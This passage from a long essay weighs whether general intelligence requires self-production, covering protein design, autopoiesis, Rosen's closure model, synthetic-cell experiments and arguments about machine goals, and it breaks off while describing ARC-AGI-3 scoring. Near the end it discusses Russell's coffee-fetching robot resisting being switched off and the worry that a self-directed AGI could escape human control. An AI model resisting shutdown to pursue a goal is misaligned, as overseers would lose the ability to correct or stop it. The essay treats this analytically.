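Denton was much closer to the truth about designing proteins. Twenty kinds of amino acid can form 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, different chains of 100, and hardly any would fold properly. In 1988 Lynne Regan and William DeGrado designed a protein of 74 amino acids, but it consisted of four copies of the same spiral segment, and its interior was loosely packed. In 2003, a year after Denton's essay appeared, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues reported Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature. Its measured structure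 matched the design almost exactly. By 2016 Baker's group and others had designed a barrel-shaped protein of 184 amino acids.

Predicting the shape of natural proteins took longer. Kurzweil had expected supercomputers to do it by calculating the forces between atoms. Instead, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures and the sequences of related proteins, did it in 2020. In a blind test, it predicted most of the structures about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Kurzweil was right about methods of this type, although he had expected a different one to solve this problem. The success came several years after the date Denton had suggested to him. Predicting the final shape does not fully explain how a protein chain folds into it, which biologists still study.

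Researchers now use related networks in reverse, to design proteins. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, starts with amino acids at random positions and adjusts them all together over many steps until they form a plausible protein. A second network then chooses a sequence that should fold into that shape. The group tested proteins it had designed to attach to particular targets, and about one in five did. Earlier methods had often required testing thousands. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a language model trained on DNA to write whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the roughly 300 genomes worked.

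These results bear on Denton's claim that the parts of organic wholes exist only in the whole. Proteins illustrate his point, since a segment that forms a spiral inside a protein often loses its shape if a chemist cuts it out. RFdiffusion shapes the whole chain at once, much as Denton thought a designer would have to. He was right about the kind of method that would work, but the need for it was no reason for pessimism, since engineers can design wholes whose parts get their *form* from one another.

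His contrast still holds for how the parts are made. No protein makes its own amino acids or strings them together. To test whether a newly designed protein folds, biochemists usually encode its sequence in DNA and put the DNA into *E. coli*. The bacterium's ribosomes then make the protein, along with the proteins for more ribosomes.

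## Systems that make their own parts

Denton's best argument does not depend on his claims about replication and self-assembly. An organism makes its own parts and has to keep making them because they wear out. A mouse replaces most of the protein in its liver within a couple of weeks, while its liver stays the same size. Penrose's blocks copy themselves and DNA tiles arrange themselves, but people have to make the blocks and tiles first. If continuous self-production is what separates organisms from machines, computer viruses and robot swarms are not counterexamples, since neither makes the hardware it runs on.

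### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela called such self-production *autopoiesis* and presented the idea in English in a 1974 paper with Ricardo Uribe. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to that paper, Beer observes that scientists usually define life by its components or its characteristics. Both kinds of definition have trouble with ordinary cases. A bacterium that has just died still has its components, and a mule cannot reproduce, although reproduction is on most lists of characteristics.

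Maturana and Varela defined life by its organisation, as a system that continually makes its own components and boundary. *Is Research on “Synthetic Cells” Moving to the Next Level?* notes that the system also keeps breaking these components down and uses energy from outside.

A mule meets this definition even though it is sterile. Its cells constantly make proteins and membranes, and it renews the lining of its gut every few days. A computer virus can make a million copies of itself, but each copy is a file that does nothing to maintain itself. The virus doesn't repair a bit that decays on the disk, and it needs no energy to persist when the disk is unplugged. Self-production and replication are therefore separate abilities. Maturana and Varela considered reproduction secondary, because a thing has to exist before it can make another like itself.

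### Organisational closure

No organism makes everything it uses. *E. coli* needs sugar and salts, and people need vitamins, so "makes its own parts" requires a more exact meaning. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis never specified which parts a living system has to make. They answer that it has to make its *constraints*, and they define the idea in three steps:

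- A *constraint* changes how a process goes, while the process leaves it unchanged over the time the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds a molecule, and it eventually decays, but each reaction leaves it as it was.
- One constraint *depends* on another if the second guides a process that makes or repairs the first. An enzyme depends on the ribosomes that built it.
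- A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends directly on another member of the set and helps to produce another member. The set must also not divide into two closed sets, so two separate bacteria don't count as one system.

Sugar is not a constraint, because the cell uses it up. A closed system can therefore import its food, and it must, because it needs energy.

In *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell*, the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr shows how a real cell could meet such a requirement. Metabolism, driven by enzymes, makes the cell's molecules, including the amino-acid chains that become proteins. These chains must fold before they can work, and they fold properly only in an interior with suitable acidity and salt concentrations, often with the help of other proteins. Transport proteins in the membrane maintain that interior by moving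 salts, nutrients and waste in and out. Metabolism also makes the chains for these transport proteins, which fold in the same interior.

| Constraint | What it guides | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | The making of molecules, including protein chains | The interior, where new enzymes fold |
| Interior of the cell | The folding and joining of those chains | The transporters, which control its salts |
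| Transporters | The passage of substances through the membrane | The interior, where new transporters fold, and the enzymes behind their chains |

If the transporters fail, the salts drift to the wrong concentrations, new proteins fold badly, and the cell cannot replace the transporters. This is a more precise version of Denton's remark that the parts of an organism exist only in the whole, and it is easier to test because it identifies what each part contributes to the others.

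Montévil and Mossio admit that biologists have no complete description of closure in any organism, and they call such a description a "theoretical horizon". They infer closure from the many dependencies that biologists have traced. This inference is reasonable because a bacterium that could not replace one of its essential constraints would sooner or later die out.

### Flames and factories

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns and supplies more heat, and the rising gas draws in fresh air. But a candle-maker supplied the wick that brings wax to the flame, and the flame gradually destroys the wick. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes and eddies, which use up a source of energy but, unlike organisms, do not build constraints that build further constraints. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*,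 consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but say it is controversial whether self-organising physical systems have some simpler form of self-determination.

A cycle is not enough for closure either. In the water cycle, sea becomes cloud, cloud becomes rain and rain becomes river, but Montévil and Mossio point out that no stage acts as a constraint on the others. The ground and the sun act as constraints, but the water cycle does not produce them.

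A car factory has constraints, such as presses and moulds, but it makes cars and buys its presses from other companies. Rietman, Colt and Tuszynski (2011), in *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology*, compare ordinary manufacturing to a chain of reactions with an open loop, which an organism closes by making its own parts.

Still, closure is not defined in terms of cells or carbon. Suppose that NASA's imagined lunar factory made all of its own parts, including the chips that control it. Its lathe would be a constraint, because cutting a bolt leaves the lathe almost unchanged. When the lathe eventually wore out, the other machines would make its replacement, just as it had made parts for them. If the factory renewed itself this way, it would seem to have closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense, though it might not be autopoietic, since it need not make a boundary around itself.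 Denton's contrast would then apply to the machines people have built so far, but not to machines in general.

### Rosen's model

Robert Rosen thought organisms and machines differed much more fundamentally. He argued that no machine could have this kind of closure, and that no algorithm could simulate a system that had it.

Rosen distinguished two answers to the question of why a thing exists: the material it came from, and whatever turned that material into the thing. He called the second its *efficient cause*, after Aristotle. When an enzyme in a cell turns sugar into a product, for example, the sugar is the material and the enzyme is the efficient cause. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) presents his model as follows.

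1. Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients, *A*, into the cell's products, *B*. In symbols, *B* = *f*(*A*). Here *f* stands roughly for the enzymes.
2. Enzymes wear out, so a second function, which Rosen called repair, makes new ones from the products: *f* = Φ(*B*).
3. Something must also make the repair function. Rosen called this third function replication, though it has nothing to do with having offspring: Φ = β(*f*).

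Something must then make β, something else must make that, and so on. Rosen stopped this regress by using *B* in place of β, so that the third equation becomes Φ = *B*(*f*). Each of the three functions is now the product of another. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and considered this closure the defining property of life.

The third equation is the weakest part of the model. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, the replication function does not follow from the rest of the model and should simply be assumed. Mossio and colleagues find the equation biologically implausible. If Φ stands for the cell's nucleic acids, the equation treats enzymes, *f*, as the raw material for making them, but cells need enzymes for that process without using them as raw material. *Relational Biology II*, a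 blog post presenting Hofmeyr's model as an alternative, explains that Rosen started from the mathematics and set aside the biological interpretation.

Rosen made his claim about algorithms in *Life Itself* (1991), arguing that any system a computer can simulate can be divided into separate elements, each with its own states. In a closed system, however, the same element does more than one job. Separating the jobs requires a new element for each, and every new element needs something to make it, so the regress returns. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* describes how his followers used this argument to treat complexity as a sharp distinction, while most biologists who simulate cells treat it as a matter of degree. Rosen's followers define a complex system as one whose components refer to themselves, and hold that no Turing machine can compute it.

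### The replies to Rosen

Mossio and colleagues answered Rosen by solving his equations. They used the lambda calculus, a mathematical language of functions that can compute anything a Turing machine can. Any expression in it can act on any other, including itself. Write (*xy*) for the result of applying *x* to *y*. Substituting the first and third of Rosen's equations into the second gives

*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*).

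Let *G* be the operation that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). The task is to find an *f* that *G* leaves unchanged. Let *w* be the expression that turns any *x* into *G*(*xx*). Applying *w* to itself gives *ww* = *G*(*ww*), so *f* = *ww* is a solution, and *B* and Φ follow from it. As in Kleene's theorem, the same expression is used as both a function and its input.

To work out *f* in this solution, a computer must first work out *fA*, which requires *f* again, so it runs for ever without producing anything. Rosen had required a simulation to stop after a finite number of steps. Mossio and colleagues accept that their cycle never stops, but reply that any useful theory of computation has to include programs that never stop. They offer the solution only as proof that one exists, not as a description of metabolism.

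But solutions that do stop are easy to find. Suppose that programs *f*, *B* and Φ all ignore their inputs, and that *f* prints *B*, *B* prints Φ, and Φ prints *f*. All three of Rosen's equations then hold. Programmers write such relays for fun, and one passes through more than 100 programming languages before returning to the first. These programs refute the claim that no algorithm can satisfy the equations. They also show that a system can satisfy the equations without plausibly modelling metabolism, since *f* ignores the input that represents food.

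Some of Rosen's defenders based his claim on a kind of circularity called impredicativity. A definition is *impredicative* if it defines a thing by referring to a collection that includes that thing, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey argued in 2006 that computers cannot handle closed systems because these systems involve such definitions. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable. By 2008 Chemero and Turvey had conceded that there is no necessary connection between impredicativity and non-computability.

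On the website of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin, Hofmeyr describes a formal language whose letters, words, sentences and paragraphs correspond to chemical elements, small molecules, large molecules and assemblies of these. He says the language can describe a system that writes its own production rules, which makes the system closed in Rosen's sense.

Rosen's claim survives only as a distinction that his critics accept. When a computer simulates a cell, the enzymes become data, and the computer's processor, which the program did not make, carries out every step. Mossio and colleagues agree that in this sense "life itself" is not computable. But the processor also carries out every step in a simulation of a candle, so the distinction gives no special reason to think that algorithms cannot model organisms.

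Gutierrez and colleagues (2010) reported that nobody seriously disputed that organisms must make their own catalysts, and that the dispute was over the corollary about simulation. That dispute continues. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) accepts the solution in the lambda calculus. *Closing the Loop* (2024) defends Rosen, arguing that critics have often misunderstood him and that his point was about models that compute one step at a time.

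*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen more strongly, relying on proofs by his former student Aloisius Louie. It argues that closure is all-or-nothing, and that adding components to a machine cannot produce it, just as adding ever shorter straight segments cannot produce a true curve. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. A necklace is also either open or closed, yet adding the last link closes it. The lunar factory would likewise become closed when it started making the last part it had been importing.

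Computers have simulated systems that make their own parts. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) implemented a simple version of Rosen's model. In 2025 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the full life cycle of a very simple bacterium, including its growth, DNA replication and division. The simulation left out a great deal, so it does not show that a program could capture everything about an organism. Jaeger thinks that none could, although he grants that algorithms can imitate closure. Mossio and colleagues also suspect that a full model of life might not be computable, but for a different reason. The contents of a cell may behave chaotically, in which case rounding errors would eventually make a simulation diverge from the cell. Weather forecasts have the same problem, so it is not specific to living things.

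### The first computer model

The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe included a computer model of autopoiesis. In the model, three kinds of particle move at random on a grid. When two *substrate* particles meet near a *catalyst*, they become a *link*. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst cannot. Links also decay back into substrate at random, which opens gaps in the ring. In the published run, links made inside the ring drifted into a gap and closed it.

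In the 1990s Barry McMullin and Varela tried to reproduce this result and found that the published rules did not work. The links inside the ring joined to one another before reaching a gap, and could then no longer move. An old listing of the original program contained a rule that the paper had not mentioned, which stopped free links from joining near a chain. With that rule restored, the rings repaired themselves as the paper had reported, but readers had relied on its incomplete description for more than twenty years.

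The model also falls short of closure for a reason unrelated to the missing rule, because the ring depends on a catalyst that no reaction in the model makes. The catalyst never decays, so the model leaves out the hardest part of self-production, which is replacing the parts that make other parts.

Chemists then tried to build self-producing systems out of real molecules, and this work led to today's research on synthetic cells. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich reported experiments on vesicles, tiny bubbles with walls made of fatty acids. Two reactions competed in them: one made more fatty acid from a supplied ingredient, and the other destroyed fatty acid. The vesicles grew, shrank or stayed roughly the same size depending on how fast each reaction ran. Unlike the Cornell cubes, they produced their own boundary, but the chemists had to supply everything else.

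### The minimal cell

Other researchers started from a living cell and removed whatever it could do without. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with 473 genes, about half as many as the institute's synthetic cell of 2010. The researchers did not know what 149 of the genes did, which suggests that biologists are far from a complete description of closure. The cell divided about every three hours, but its offspring varied widely in shape and size. In 2021 researchers reported that restoring seven genes made it divide normally.

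Machines made the DNA for these cells in short pieces, and yeast cells joined the pieces into a whole genome. The researchers then put the genome into a bacterium of a related species and used an antibiotic to kill cells that had not taken it up. At first, the new genome relied on the old cell's ribosomes, enzymes and membrane. As the cells grew and divided, they made new parts from the new genome's instructions, which diluted the old ones. After 30 divisions, the original material is spread over about a billion cells, so a typical descendant contains hardly any of it.

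The descendants therefore make their own parts, and people wrote their genome, largely by copying and shortening a natural one. By Kurzweil's definition, they are arguably machines that produce themselves. But their first ribosomes came from a bacterium that had inherited its own, and nobody has explained how to start such a cell without another cell. Denton could fairly say that engineers edited an organism rather than built one.

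The minimal cell also illustrates the difference between closure and making everything from scratch. Unlike *E. coli*, it imports its amino acids, fats and many other ingredients from a rich broth, but it still makes the enzymes, ribosomes and transporters that act on those ingredients.

Natural selection can take this dependence further. In 2025 researchers in Japan described *Sukunaarchaeum*, a microbe with a genome of only 238,000 letters and almost no recognisable genes for metabolism. Most of its genes are for copying DNA and making RNA and proteins. Like a virus, it seems to get nearly everything else from a host, but it has the genes for its own ribosomes, which viruses lack.

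### Cells from purified parts

The most direct test of Denton's claim would be to assemble a self-producing cell from nonliving parts. *On biochemical constructors and synthetic cells* (Maerkl, 2023) describes this as one of the grand challenges of biochemistry and mentions that about 130 genes might be enough.

Most attempts begin with a mixture called PURE, which Japanese researchers introduced in 2001. It contains ribosomes, about three dozen purified proteins and the small RNA molecules that carry amino acids. If someone adds DNA, the mixture makes the proteins that the DNA encodes. It soon stops working because it uses up its ingredients and does not replace its own parts.

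To become self-producing, a machine would have to make every part at the right rate. *Elementary Growth Modes provide a molecular description of cellular self-fabrication* explains that a steadily growing cell must make its components in the proportions it already contains. Suppose a cell doubles everything else before it divides but makes only 90 new ribosomes for every 100 it has. Each daughter then gets 95% of the proper number, and if the shortfall repeats at every division, the cells have only about 60% after ten divisions. Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2025) calculate such balances for whole cells in *The design of unit cells by combining the self-reproduction systems*, but only in computational models.

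Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Tokyo achieved this balance in 2025 for part of the system. Twenty of the enzymes in PURE attach amino acids to the RNA molecules that carry them, one enzyme for each amino acid. The researchers added DNA for all twenty, adjusting the amounts so that the mixture made enough of each enzyme. They then diluted the mixture 2.5-fold 20 times, using fresh solution that lacked these enzymes. Only about one part in 90 million of the original enzymes could remain, yet the mixture still made proteins, so it must have been using enzymes it had made itself. The fresh solution still supplied ribosomes and all the other proteins.

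Ribosomes are harder to make because they have so many parts. Also in 2025, a group at Kyoto University reported that both halves of the *E. coli* ribosome had formed in a test tube, starting from DNA. The RNA and the 54 proteins were made and assembled in the same solution. But the solution was an extract of *E. coli*, which contained many helpful molecules that the researchers did not have to identify. Existing ribosomes also made the proteins for the new ones.

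In 2025, Christophe Danelon's group reported combining two other abilities inside vesicles. The vesicles contained PURE and a small synthetic genome for six proteins. Two of the proteins copied the genome, and four made fatty molecules of the kind found in the vesicle's wall. The genome had no instructions for ribosomes or for any of the proteins in PURE, so a vesicle could not replace the machinery it used to read its genome.

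| System | What it makes | What somebody or something else supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 1974 | The links in its boundary | The catalyst, the substrate and the computer |
| Zurich vesicles | The fatty acid in their walls | The ingredient for it |
| Minimal cell | Its ribosomes, enzymes, transporters and DNA | The first cell, and a rich broth |
| Tokyo mixture | Twenty enzymes | Ribosomes, the other proteins, DNA and ingredients |
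| Kyoto ribosomes | Both halves of a ribosome | An extract of living bacteria, including ribosomes |
| Danelon's vesicles | Copies of their DNA, and fatty molecules | Ribosomes, the PURE proteins and ingredients |

These experiments count against one of Denton's claims and support another. He wrote that the parts of organic wholes exist only in the whole, but researchers can take ribosomes and enzymes out of a bacterium, keep them in a freezer and use them months later. In that respect they resemble the cogs of a watch more than he allowed. But the ribosomes and proteins in PURE still come from living bacteria, so each of the three test-tube systems of 2025 began with something that a cell had made.

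## Whether general intelligence requires self-replication or self-production

No machine yet makes all of its own parts, so Denton's contrast between organisms and machines still applies to what engineers have built. The contrast matters for AGI only if a mind needs something that organisms have and machines lack. Whether a mind needs such a thing depends partly on how one defines general intelligence.

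### Performance or agency

Some people define AGI by what a system can do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition sets no conditions on what the system is made of or what its motives are, but a program that needed a million games to learn what a person learns in five would not meet it. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, define AGI as "work on command", which is even harder to reconcile with a machine that pursues its own goals.

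Others define general intelligence by agency. Jaeger takes his list of requirements from Herbert Roitblat: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks algorithms can manage only the first three, and only some kinds of learning. The requirement about goals matters most to his argument. He means *intrinsic* goals, which arise from a system's own organisation rather than being assigned by a designer or user. An animal's goal of staying alive is an example.

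A machine that could do any job as well as a person, but only when asked, would have general intelligence by the foundation's definition but not by Jaeger's. Further tests of its abilities wouldn't settle the disagreement. Kurzweil's definition, the best use of limited resources in reaching goals, is closer to the foundation's because it doesn't specify whose goals they are.

### Denton's inference

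Denton argued that engineers who could not build the "lesser" powers of life into a machine were unlikely to build a mind. He did not claim that these powers are enough for general intelligence, and they are not, since bacteria replicate, repair themselves and make their own parts but cannot learn chess. Infertility is a better test of his view. It does not make people less intelligent, so a thinker need not be able to replicate. The cells that do most of a person's thinking don't replicate either, since most neurons in the human cortex form before birth and never divide again.

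But these cases don't show that a thinker can do without self-production. An infertile person's body still makes its own proteins and membranes, and a neuron that never divides still replaces its molecules all the time. People with artificial hearts come slightly closer, because they can think even though the pump can't renew itself, but the rest of their body still makes its own parts. Every undisputed example of general intelligence so far is an animal that produces itself.

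The fact that all intelligent animals produce themselves is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence requires self-production. They all inherited self-production from the same distant ancestors, so they are closer to one example than to billions. Traits that occur together in animals also need not occur together in machines. Every animal that flies can heal, for example, but aeroplanes fly without being able to mend a broken wing.

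Denton was arguing about likelihood, so he didn't need self-production to be strictly necessary. But his argument does assume that the lesser powers are easier to build than the greater ones, and engineers have not found this to be true. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody has yet built a machine that regrows its tissue like a flatworm. Denton could fairly reply that proving a theorem is not conscious reflection, but then his ladder of powers has little bearing on the abilities that most forecasts of AGI are about.

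Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much weight the inference keeps:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(failure so far, if minds can be built) / P(failure so far, if they cannot).

Here "failure so far" means that nobody has built a self-producing machine. Suppose the probability that engineers can build a mind was 50% before considering this failure. Suppose also that the failure had a probability of 0.95 if they can't build a mind and 0.8 if they can, because few engineers have tried. The odds that they can build a mind become 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84 to 1, so the probability falls from 50% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever the failure was likely either way. To get a large drop, Denton would need a reason to think that building a mind depends on building something that produces itself.

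### Goals of one's own

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer such a reason. Their main argument has three premises:

1. A system with general intelligence must be able to choose and revise its own goals, and to deal with problems that nobody has defined for it.
2. Only a system that produces itself has goals of its own.
3. Algorithms do not produce themselves.

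If all three are true, no algorithm can have general intelligence, however large it is or however much data its developers train it on.

Roli and colleagues argue that to have a goal, a system must want something, and to want something it must need something. They trace such needs to self-production. A bacterium needs sugar because it will fall apart if it cannot keep rebuilding itself. It also controls what crosses its membrane and can respond to its surroundings, so it can swim towards sugar and away from poison. By "choice", they mean only that the bacterium selects one behaviour from several, and that the selection depends partly on its internal organisation. They don't suppose that it is conscious of any of this.

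They contrast this with the usual definition of an agent in AI, which covers anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. They say such an agent has no "freedom from immediacy", because its inputs entirely determine its outputs. This is unconvincing as it stands. Two language models can respond differently to the same question because training gave them different weights, and the same model can respond differently depending on what came earlier in the conversation. If depending on one's internal history were enough for agency, these models would have some. The argument therefore has to rest on self-production, not on the contrast between acting and reacting.

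Jaeger connects goals to ill-defined problems using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a chessboard, somebody has already specified every possible position and move. An organism lives in a large world, where it must first work out what its problem is. Jaeger argues that a program cannot do this by searching for the relevant facts, because it would need a defined set of facts to search, and defining that set requires already knowing what is relevant. He says that everything and nothing is relevant to an algorithm, but organisms escape the regress because their needs make some things matter to them.

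### The uses of an engine block

Another argument by Roli and colleagues concerns the ways an agent can use an object. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with a goal. For example, a step affords climbing to someone who wants to go up.

Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because new uses appear as people acquire new goals and other objects. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. You can know that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper without knowing that its corners are hard enough to crack a coconut.

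Roli and colleagues then argue that an algorithm works only with the categories its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. To infer that an engine block will crack a coconut, a planning program needs three facts in its data: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by the shape of the bricks. A child who also has sticky tape and a knife can make new pieces, and nobody can say beforehand what they will be.

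A robot with a body would not escape this problem, they say. Imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block as a tool. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it could not know that this discovery is useful and that "the block moved to the left" is not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, none of which follows from the others, the robot cannot tell that it is getting closer and can succeed only by "blind luck".

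They give a riddle to show how people do better. It assigns numbers to strings of digits, and any arithmetic rule that fits is very complicated. The simple rule is to count the closed loops in the digits' shapes, so 8096 would score 5, since the 8 has two loops and each of the others has one. To find this rule, the reader has to stop treating the digits as numbers.

The argument is good against the planning programs it describes, which work from lists of facts and rules, but it is much less persuasive against neural networks. A fixed set of elements does not have to limit what one can express with them. People have used the 26 letters of the English alphabet to describe inventions that nobody had imagined when it took its present form. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can photograph objects that did not exist when it was built. The argument would also apply to brains, which have a limited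 number of neurons and learn about the world through only a few senses.

Roli and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that nobody explicitly defines the categories of a deep-learning system, but reply that the algorithm and its training define them implicitly, and that the designers choose the measure of success. The claim about categories needs evidence that these implicit limits stop a network from finding new uses for things, and some of the evidence is against it. The claim about designers returns to the question of whose goals the system has. In 2023 the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked three chatbots and 256 people for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The test doesn't show that the chatbots discovered any uses, because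 they may have been recalling ones they had read about, but many of the people were presumably recalling uses too.

The coconut example has a different weakness. Somebody has already given the robot a goal, so the lack of one can't explain its failure. If it fails, that is because it searches badly, and engineers can try to improve its search. A robot that could even roughly predict the results of its actions would not need to tip over engine blocks at random.

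### Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also think AGI is impossible, but for a reason unrelated to goals. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) sets out their argument that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run in a computer. They say that doing so would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think engineers could not match even the intelligence of a crow.

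Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no one can model a brain accurately, it doesn't follow that no one can match its abilities. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling the physical process of folding. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no method can match a brain's abilities, including methods that don't model the brain.

They also deny that a machine could have a will, because every application of AI depends on human intentions, even when the intention is to produce random outputs. This is close to Jaeger's view that an algorithm always acts on somebody's behalf.

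### Where goals come from

The claim that only self-producing systems have their own goals has a problem: nobody chooses their most basic goals. Natural selection gave rabbits their hunger, since rabbits that did not look for food left no descendants. Training gives a language model its tendencies in a roughly similar way. If a goal that comes from outside cannot be one's own, then rabbits have no goals of their own either.

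Jaeger can answer that the goal's connection to the system's existence is what matters. A rabbit has to eat to stay alive, but a program uses no energy to keep itself in existence. This is a real difference, and it is much the same as the one Nicholson found between an organism and a switched-off thermostat.

This account explains a rabbit's goals better than a person's. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem that does nothing for her survival, and a hunger striker risks death for his goal. Jaeger attributes most self-sacrifice in nature to the benefit it brings to offspring and relatives, and he calls human suicide a curious exception. He could reply that all human goals, however remote from survival, grew out of a body that had something to lose. That may well be true, but it would not show that goals can arise only in this way.

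A machine might also acquire a reason to keep itself going. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off first. But the robot would have a reason to survive only as a means of fetching the coffee. A well-fed rabbit still runs from a fox, while the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee.

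Engineers can also give robots needs directly. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol that explored a room and, when their batteries ran low, headed for a lamp in their hutch, where they could recharge. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials that can sense the damage, so that the robots would have something to protect.

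Defenders of Roli and colleagues would say that these needs are still assigned. Grey Walter decided that his tortoises should seek the lamp, and a tortoise with a flat battery came to no harm. An engineer could answer the point about harm by building a robot that decayed unless it kept working. Such a robot would need spare parts from outside because it couldn't make them, but a rabbit can't make the grass it needs either. It is hard to see why only the rabbit's dependence should give rise to wanting.

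Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, avoid the problem by defining a goal more modestly, as any state that a system steers towards. They start from a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. A thirsty person, for example, can open the refrigerator, ask a waiter or, on a desert island, light a fire to attract a ship. Pezzulo and Levin compare agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium's goals extend to the sugar around it at the moment, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century.

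On this view a machine can easily have goals, though they may be small. Pezzulo and Levin still think that AI research has neglected biology. They recommend five biological principles, including growth from parts that are themselves active and the continual rebuilding of abilities. They present these as a promising way to make more flexible machines, not as the only way. Levin's laboratory has research funding from a company interested in AI inspired by biology, which is a reason for some caution about how promising the approach is.

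### Algorithms and self-production

No AI system in use produces itself, so the third premise is true at present. Jaeger grants that an algorithm could emulate autopoiesis, but he denies that the emulation would be an agent, because people would still have to supply its computer and the rules connecting its symbols to the physical world. He thinks an algorithm would have to make its own hardware according to its own goals to become an agent. That would require a new kind of computer, without today's strict separation of hardware from software, and materials much easier to reconfigure than any now available. He calls these challenges daunting and doubts that anyone will meet them soon, if at all.

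A more basic problem is that the premise compares a program with a whole animal. A brain doesn't produce itself either, since it needs the rest of the body to digest food and make blood. A whole animal should be compared with a whole machine that includes a program, such as the imagined lunar factory. If that factory made all of its own parts, it would produce itself, even though its control program was an ordinary algorithm. Roli and colleagues could still say that the program would be confined to the categories its designers gave it. But they would then be relying on their argument about engine blocks, and the factory's ability to make its own parts would not have helped the program get beyond those categories.

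Roli and colleagues argue only that algorithms can't achieve AGI, and suggest that engineers might get round this limit by building robots or computing devices from living cells. Jaeger predicts for the same reason that any AGI will come from a biological laboratory. Judged by performance, such laboratories have a long way to go. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons in a dish had improved at the video game Pong, which a very simple program can play perfectly.

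Roli and colleagues also warn that an AGI that chose its own goals would *by definition* not be aligned with human interests, and that people might be unable to control it. "By definition" is too strong, since your friends choose their own goals and may still share some of yours. But their worry explains why a company might prefer a machine that does only what people ask, even if a machine with its own goals were possible.

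### Games that do not state their goals

The first premise is that general intelligence requires goals of one's own. If that is wrong, a machine that does only what people ask could still be generally intelligent. The example of an interpreter suggests that it is wrong, because she spends the day expressing other people's thoughts for other people's purposes, and we don't think her less intelligent while she does it. Defenders of the premise can reply that she constantly sets smaller goals for herself, such as finding out which of two meanings a speaker intended, and that she can do so because she cares whether the conversation succeeds. It is unclear whether a system that cares about nothing could set those smaller goals well.

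The ARC Prize Foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, is directly relevant here. Released in March 2026, it consists of puzzle games without instructions. *Schema* (2026) describes them as grids of 64 by 64 squares in which the player has to discover the rules and the objective. A player might find that one key moves a block, then that the block opens a gate, and later that reaching a certain square completes the level. Later levels combine these discoveries in harder ways. The foundation has published 25 games and withholds another 110 for its own evaluations and a competition, so that developers cannot train models on them.

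The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If people who are new to a level need *h* actions and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. Later levels carry more weight, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, and so on. The score for a game cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.

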